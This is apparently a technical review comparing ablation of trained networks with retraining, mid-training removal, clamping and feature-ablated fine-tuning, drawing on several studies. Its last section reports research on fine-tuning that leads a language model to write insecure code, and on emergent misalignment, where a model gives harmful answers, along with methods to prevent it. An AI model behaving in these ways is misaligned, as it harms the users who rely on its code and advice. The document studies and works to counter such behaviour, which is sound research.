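Tian says that ablation overstates the blocks' contribution because it credits them with a summary that a network can get without them. This is right as a claim about what long reach adds to a design. But the ablation drop accurately measures what the trained network loses, and it is similar in all five rows. The summary mainly affects how much worse a network does when it is trained without the blocks. The ablated network still has normalisation layers in its first block and before its output, but its weights were not trained to get the answer from those layers alone.

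The ablation results also varied more between seeds. On the real genomes, the drop after ablation had a standard deviation of 0.0701, 6.7 times that of the drop after retraining without the component. The ablation drop varied less relative to its mean, with a standard deviation of 24% of the mean, against 58% for retraining. These are rough estimates because they come from only three seeds.

Ablation and retraining also led to different conclusions about difficulty when Tian removed only the six blocks with the longest range. With ablation, the network kept 0.79 of its above-chance accuracy at the easiest level but only 0.28 at the hardest. With retraining, it kept 0.97 and 0.90. A researcher who had only ablated the blocks would conclude that harder tasks require much more long-range context.

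Gaps this large occur only under particular conditions. When ancestry switched about ten times per sequence, the summary was less useful, and the performance drop from training without the component rose from 0.045 to 0.169. Tian also read the code of 13 published models for tasks with long runs of one label, and only two had normalisation layers of this kind.

### Bypass neurons that help training

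In Keskin's spiking networks, by contrast, ablating the bypass neurons after training harmed few networks, but fewer networks learned when trained without them. Keskin trained two networks from each of 50 seeds, one with the 40 bypass neurons and one without, and gave both the same initial recurrent weights. A network counted as having learned if its validation accuracy ever reached 0.80. Of the 50 networks with bypass neurons, 49 learned, compared with 35 of the 50 without. The networks that learned had nearly the same mean accuracy, 0.990 with the neurons and 0.986 without.

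If every failed network stayed at chance, the mean drop from retraining without the bypass neurons is about 0.14, nearly seven times the mean drop from ablation. Keskin concludes that these neurons make learning more reliable but are mostly unnecessary afterwards.

The statistical test needs a correction, though it doesn't change the verdict. Keskin used Fisher's exact test, which treats the 100 networks as independent, and got a one-sided p-value of 0.00009. But the networks come in pairs that share a seed, which calls for McNemar's test. It counts only the seeds where one network learned and the other failed. Keskin does not report the pairs, but the totals allow only two possibilities:

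| Did the one seed that failed with bypass neurons also fail without them? | Seeds where only the network with them learned | Seeds where only the network without them learned | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| No | 15 | 1 | 0.0005 |

The 30% failure rate is much less certain. In another experiment, Keskin trained the first 25 of these seeds without bypass neurons, and only two failed, which Keskin describes as reproducible failures. If the same two were the only failures among those seeds in the main experiment, 13 of the other 25 must have failed, giving failure rates of 8% in one half and 52% in the other. If 15 failures fell at random among 50 seeds, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.15% of the time.

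A separate set of 13 seeds, also trained without bypass neurons, had no failures. If the true failure rate were 30%, the chance of that would be $0.7^{13}$, or about 1%. Keskin calls the result consistent with the 30% rate, but such a low probability is evidence against it. The later seeds should be no harder than the earlier ones, so something else may have changed between runs, such as the software or a setting. The first 25 seeds alone would not have been good evidence that the bypass neurons help.

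Other parts of the claim are also open to question:

- The bypass neurons respond quickly, but they also provide a direct route from input to output. Keskin did not train networks with a plain direct connection instead, and names this as the most important missing control. Any shortcut might have helped as much.
- Keskin argues that the failed networks were not just slow, because the two with published learning curves stayed at about 50% accuracy for all 50 passes through the data. But abilities can appear suddenly after a long plateau, as Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia, so longer training might have rescued some of them.
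- Keskin reports no significant difference in accuracy between the networks that learned. A t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.005, so there may be a real difference, though it is only 0.4 percentage points.

The 20 networks in the ablation experiment came from different seeds, so Keskin did not measure both $D_s$ and $R_s$ for any one seed. A follow-up could ablate the bypass neurons in the 14 or 15 networks that learned when their counterparts failed, which would take little compute. If those networks kept their accuracy, the neurons would be needed to learn the task from those starting points, but not to perform it afterwards.

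### Earlier arguments for retraining

The argument for retraining after a removal is older than these experiments, and an influential version concerned inputs instead of components. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) evaluated methods that rank an image's pixels by their importance to a classifier. A common check was to blank out the top-ranked pixels and measure how far accuracy fell. But a classifier that has never seen such images may fail because they are unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues therefore blanked out pixels in the training images too and trained new networks on them, a procedure they called remove-and-retrain.

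In their control, blanking out 90% of the pixels at random cut an existing ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, so retraining recovered more than four fifths of the lost accuracy.

Retraining can also hide dependence. If neighbouring pixels carry the same information, a new network can use whichever ones are left, even if the original relied on the missing ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the network they test is different from the one whose pixels they ranked. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found that the procedure persistently favours blurry rankings.

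Pruning deletes the less important parts of a trained network and then trains the rest a little further. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), Liu, Sun and colleagues trained pruned designs again from random weights. On CIFAR-10, a pruned version of the image classifier VGG-16 scored 93.41%. The same design scored 93.62% when trained from scratch for as many passes through the data as the original network, and 93.78% when trained with as much computation as the original. Keeping the trained weights gave no advantage when pruning removed whole channels, but it did help when pruning removed individual weights from ImageNet classifiers.

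Later researchers disagreed about how general this was. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) found that pruned networks beat freshly trained ones if the further training used a better learning rate. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, repeated the comparison on a language model with 8 billion weights that they had trained on 200 billion tokens. They removed half of it and trained the rest on 50 billion more. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks for two ways of choosing what to remove:

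| What they removed | Pruned model | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Half of the individual weights (Wanda method) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

For the model with half its layers, the inherited weights look valuable after the shorter training run but unnecessary after the longer one. The performance drop from retraining without a component can likewise depend on the amount of training, so a researcher who reports the drop should also state that amount.

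### Testing several parts together

Designers usually want to know about several parts at once, and one part's value may depend on which others are present. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a language model with about 51 million weights. Sengupta chose a balanced set of 16 of the 32 possible combinations and trained each from two seeds, for a total of 32 runs of about 300 million tokens each.

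The effect of a change is the mean loss of the 16 runs that include it minus the mean loss of the 16 that don't. Negative numbers favour the change:

| Change | Average effect on loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts: many small MLP blocks, of which each token uses a few | −0.0983 |
| Muon, a different optimiser | −0.0506 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent memory, in place of six of the eight attention layers | −0.0365 |
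| Extra normalisation | −0.0194 |
| A gate on the output of attention | +0.0018 |

Every run contributes to all five comparisons. Repeated runs of one design had a standard deviation of about 0.0036 nats, so each average effect has a standard error of 0.0013 nats. Comparing each change separately with a common baseline at the same precision would take 16 runs of each of six designs, or 96 in total.

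Adding the gate to the plain model lowered the loss by 0.019 nats in one seed, but its average effect across the combinations was close to zero, so a single comparison can be misleading. The benefits of Muon and the DeltaNet hybrid also partly overlapped. If more complicated interactions are negligible, Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 nats in models without the hybrid and by 0.038 in models with it.

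Sengupta ran only half the combinations, those with an odd number of the changes. The gate's effect therefore can't be separated from a joint effect of the other four changes, and the interaction between any two changes can't be separated from a joint effect of the other three. Running the missing combinations could separate these effects, but adding more seeds could not.

Sengupta also compared complete recipes, so the cause of a gain is not always clear. The experts raised the total number of weights to about 161 million, although each token used only about 52 million. Some of their benefit may come from the extra capacity. Sengupta made the MLP blocks narrower to offset the weights added by the gate, which may have hidden some of the gate's benefit.

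### Costs and uses

Ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks takes 156 evaluations of one trained model. Training without each part from the start would take 156 training runs per seed. The gap widens with scale. Sun and colleagues trained a standard variant of their model on 100 billion tokens. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running a model, so training one such variant takes about as much computation as 300,000 ablations tested on a million tokens each. Small networks are more manageable, and Tian did all 729 training runs on a single consumer graphics card.

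Some components can't be left out from the start because they form only during training. A designer can remove an attention head from GPT-2 small's design, but can't choose a future name-mover head to remove, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable until training begins. A new model with one head fewer might develop name-movers in other heads. Its score would indicate how many heads the design needs, not what the original model's name-movers do. Training-time ablation works for parts that the designer can specify in advance, such as a layer, a type of normalisation or a separate group of neurons.

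Ablating a trained network is the right way to test which parts its answers rely on, what a fault in one part would do, or whether an engineer can delete a part without further training. Training-time ablation suits decisions about what to build next, provided that the new network gets a fair training budget and suitable settings. Showing that a part is needed only for learning requires both tests, preferably on the same random seeds.

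## Removing a component partway through training

Ablating a component of a finished network shows whether the network depends on it, but not when that dependence formed. Training without the component doesn't show this either, because the dependence never forms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, similarly points out that ablating an induction head at the end of training shows that an ability depends on the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

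Researchers can learn more by intervening during training:

| Design | What the researcher does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint ablation | Ablates the component in copies saved during training | When the network starts to depend on it |
| Mid-training removal | Removes the component at a chosen moment and trains on | Whether the other weights can still learn to do without it |
| Clamping | Holds part of the computation fixed while the rest learns | Which parts slow down the learning of others |
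| Fine-tuning with the component off | Trains a finished network further without it | Whether further training changes what the network does without it |

Let $h_{s,t}$ be the network from seed $s$ that loses the component at epoch $t$ (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then trains until the planned end, epoch $T$. The cost of the removal is

$$C_s(t) = M(f_s) - M(h_{s,t}).$$

At $t=0$ this is the retraining cost $R_s$, and at $t=T$ it is the drop from ablation, $D_s$. Between the two, a high value may mean that the other weights can't recover, or only that they had too little training left to do so.

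### How a removal can trap a network

The two-path network from the first section shows that the worst moment can be in the middle. Its output is $y = c(px+qx)$, and start B begins with $c=0$, $p=1$ and $q=-0.5$. Suppose a researcher sets $p$ to zero at some moment, keeps it there, and continues training for as long as necessary:

| Removal of path P | $c$ | $q$ | Accuracy just after removal | Accuracy after further training |
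|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | −0.50 | 50% | 100% |
| Partway through | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0% | Never recovers |
| After training | 0.80 | −0.13 | 0% | 100% |

Without P, the network succeeds only if $c$ and $q$ have the same sign. After the early removal, $c$ becomes negative, and after the late one, $q$ becomes positive. In the middle case, $c$ and $q$ are equally far from zero, so both shrink towards zero and the updates vanish. The network stays stuck only if the removal happens at exactly that moment. If it happens slightly earlier or later, the network recovers slowly.

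### Keskin's timed removals

Keskin tested for such an effect in the spiking networks with 40 bypass neurons. Keskin set the bypass neurons' weights to zero at one of five points during the 50 epochs of training and kept them at zero from then on. A network again counted as failing if it never reached a validation accuracy of 0.80.

| Removal at epoch | Networks | Failures | Share of total learning rate still to come |
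|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 13 | 2 | 80% |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 61% |
| 25 | 12 | 1 | 18% |
| 50 | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The last column follows from Keskin's training schedule. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell from 0.001 to almost zero along half a cosine wave.

Keskin proposes a "dependency trap" in which the recurrent neurons co-adapt to the bypass neurons' signal between epochs 5 and 25, and removing that signal then disrupts weights that can't recover. The best evidence is seed 400044, which reached an accuracy of 0.995 when trained without bypass neurons from the start, but only 0.530 when they were removed at epoch 5 and 0.892 at epoch 10. The initial weights were the same in all three runs, so they can't explain the failure by themselves.

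But the four failures came from only three seeds, since seed 400055 failed at both epoch 10 and epoch 25. Removal at epoch 50 comes after training has finished, so the only real comparison is with epoch 0. If the four failures had fallen at random among the 50 removals before epoch 50, there would have been about a 29% chance that none fell at epoch 0.

The comparison also depends on there being no failures at epoch 0. If the true failure rate were 30%, as in Keskin's 50-seed comparison, that result would have only about a 1% chance of occurring. If 30% is nevertheless right, then removing the neurons partway through, which failed in 4 of 37 runs (11%), is safer than never having them, the opposite of what a trap would predict.

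Each network's score is apparently its best accuracy over the whole run, including the epochs before removal, since the epoch-50 networks had no later epochs to score. Seed 400055 scored at most 0.556 with removal at epoch 25, so it hadn't learned the task in 25 epochs with its bypass neurons. It reached only 0.864 when it kept them throughout. This looks like a slow learner that lost its bypass neurons too early, rather than a working network that depended on them. Co-adaptation could start before accuracy rises, but Keskin did not measure it. With this scoring, a network that reached 0.99 and then collapsed after removal would also count as a success, even though it would be the clearest kind of trap.

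Removing a component later also leaves the network less time to recover. At epoch 25, half the epochs remain, but only 18% of the learning rate summed over the whole run. Lack of time can't easily explain why seed 400044 failed after removal at epoch 5, when 80% of that sum remained.

A better test would train every network for a full 50 epochs after the removal, with a fresh learning-rate schedule. It would record accuracy just before the removal, just after it and at the end, and compare the results with those from removing 40 random recurrent neurons at the same epoch. It would also need many more seeds. If the true failure rates were 15% and 5%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 140 networks per condition.

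### Learning rates and recovery

Experiments that alter the training data show how much the learning rate schedule can matter. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found that a temporary defect in the input can do permanent harm, depending on when it starts and how long it lasts. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated their main experiment by training an image classifier on heavily pixelated pictures and then on clear ones. The early training left a lasting gap in accuracy, but resetting the learning rate when the clear pictures began almost closed it. The comparison with Keskin is indirect because Pawlak changed the data rather than the network. Pruning is a closer comparison, and *Optimizing Learning Rate Schedules for Iterative Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites an earlier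 finding that networks recover more easily when pruned at a high learning rate.

Positional embeddings show no sign of a mid-training trap. Gelberg and colleagues also removed them at different points in a training run of 16,000 steps:

| Removal at step | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23.77 |
| 8,000 | 22.42 |
| 14,000 | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

Removing the embeddings later did less harm, and removing them at step 14,000 did almost none. Gelberg and colleagues call the embeddings a temporary scaffold, useful for learning but unnecessary afterwards. However, they raised the learning rate after the removal at step 14,000, which may have helped. They also tested removal at only two intermediate points, so they could have missed a short period when it does more harm.

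*Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a similar removal in a much larger model, with 120 billion weights. The developers dropped the positional encoding before the final phase of training, while the learning rate was still high. The loss rose by about 0.12 nats (a 13% rise in perplexity) and then recovered quickly. The model depended on the encoding when it was dropped, but a little more training removed most of that dependence.

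### Clamping parts of a network while the rest learns

A researcher can also supply a finished component from the start of training and see what becomes easier to learn. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, called clamping, for small transformers. Their inspiration was optogenetics, which lets neuroscientists control the activity of chosen neurons with light.

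The transformers had two layers with eight attention heads each. Every input contained two labeled pictures, then a third picture of the same kind as one of the first two. The labels changed from input to input, so the model had to find the matching picture and copy its label. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly, as induction heads formed in the second layer.

Singh and colleagues suspected that several parts had to develop together. A simplified version of their mathematical model has three numbers and the loss

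$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = bc\,(1-abc).$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, the first update to $a$ is proportional to about 0.01. If the researcher holds $b$ and $c$ at 1, the first update is proportional to 0.9, or 90 times as much. Learning then proceeds smoothly from the start, whereas with all three free to change it is very slow at first and then speeds up.

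They then clamped different parts of the transformer's computation:

| What they held at its ideal value | How the rest learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Similar plateau and jump |
| The whole first-layer step | Sharper jump, about 75,000 iterations |
| Finding the matching picture | Smooth, with no plateau |
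| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a jump of about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and copying | Nearly smooth |

They concluded that the sudden rise comes from three parts that develop together: passing information from the previous token, matching the pictures, and copying the label. The first-layer clamp also made the task slightly easier, because it separated signals that the network normally has to separate on its own.

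Checkpoint ablation would not have revealed the difference between these parts. When Singh and colleagues supplied perfect matching to saved checkpoints from an ordinary run, in which copying had developed while matching was still poor, copying still seemed to appear in a jump. Copying developed smoothly in the clamped run, where matching already worked.

Clamping weights gave results that depended on the random seed, so activations were clamped instead. A new second layer learned quickly on top of a fully trained first layer from the same seed, but more slowly on one from another seed. The first layers from the two seeds performed the same function but wrote their results in different directions of the residual stream.

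They also trained the transformer with only one second-layer head active throughout. It could learn the task with any one of the eight heads, but more slowly than with all eight. Extra heads can therefore speed up learning even if the finished network doesn't need them.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, used clamping to test when one ability makes another possible. The researchers trained a similar transformer on data that it could solve only by partly memorising which label belongs to which picture. They then fixed its second-layer and output weights at values from different checkpoints and trained the rest on data that required reading the labels from the input. This second ability formed only when the fixed weights had been saved after about 9.8 to 31.5 million training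 sequences. Singh and colleagues suggest that later weights had become too specialised to reuse. Because they fixed weights instead of activations, some of the failures might reflect poor compatibility between the fixed and trained weights.

### Fine-tuning with features switched off

Researchers also switch off components while fine-tuning a finished model, usually to prevent or remove unwanted behaviour. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on insecure code that carried explicit warnings not to use it. The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of tests, up from 16.7% before fine-tuning.

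Enkhbayar then selected four sparse-autoencoder features that were active when a model wrote insecure code. Switching them off at inference left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Fine-tuning with them switched off reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of general coding ability.

Enkhbayar attributes the contrast to redundancy, arguing that other circuits compensate when the features are off and that only training can change the weights that store the behaviour. Backup components make the first claim plausible, but redundancy doesn't explain why fine-tuning worked. If other circuits still produce insecure code without the four features, switching those features off would not by itself cause training to change the other circuits. The change would have to come from the fine-tuning examples, which Enkhbayar does not describe. If they contained secure code, training on them might have removed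 the behaviour even with the features left on.

The features may also have been a poor choice. Enkhbayar selected them because they were active and passed a statistical test of relevance, not because changing them changed the behaviour. Amplifying features two- or fivefold had no significant effect either. The features came from layer 20 of a 26-layer model, but Enkhbayar found the strongest effects in the middle layers.

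Two control runs would separate these explanations. One fine-tunes the same model on the same examples for the same number of steps, with nothing switched off. The other switches off random features that are about equally active. All three models should then face the same test with every feature switched back on. The table shows roughly what rate of insecure code each explanation predicts:

| Fine-tuning run | If extra training explains the result | If any similar disturbance would do | If the chosen features matter |
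|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing off | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Random features off | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Chosen features off | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Enkhbayar reports neither control, so extra training remains the simplest explanation. One could test for redundancy directly by ablating larger groups of features at inference and checking whether the rate eventually falls.

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) shows the value of the first control. The experimenter gradually removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2 small while fine-tuning it, and also fine-tuned an unmodified copy for comparison. The final loss of the model without normalisation was within about 0.05 of the original's. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025) extended the result to every size of GPT-2, with only a small rise in loss. Normalisation helps keep training stable,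 but a trained model can learn to work without it.

Enkhbayar calls the fine-tuning method CAFT, for "circuit ablation fine-tuning", and cites no source for it. The abbreviation originally stood for concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025 to stop fine-tuning from teaching a model unwanted behaviour. Enkhbayar instead presents the method as a way to remove unwanted behaviour that the model has already learned. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) cites the 2025 paper among earlier attempts to constrain a model's internal representations during training.

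*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests prevention with both kinds of control. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a problem called emergent misalignment. The share of misaligned answers was 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 27.5% with random directions blocked throughout training, and 0% with directions linked to a reckless persona blocked. Extra training can't explain that difference. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the misaligned answers may have disappeared because the model learned much less.

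Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a milder method that preserved more of the intended learning. They tested which features could both cause and reverse misalignment when changed, then added a penalty for strengthening those features during fine-tuning instead of switching them off. At one penalty strength, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. But misalignment returned with longer fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.
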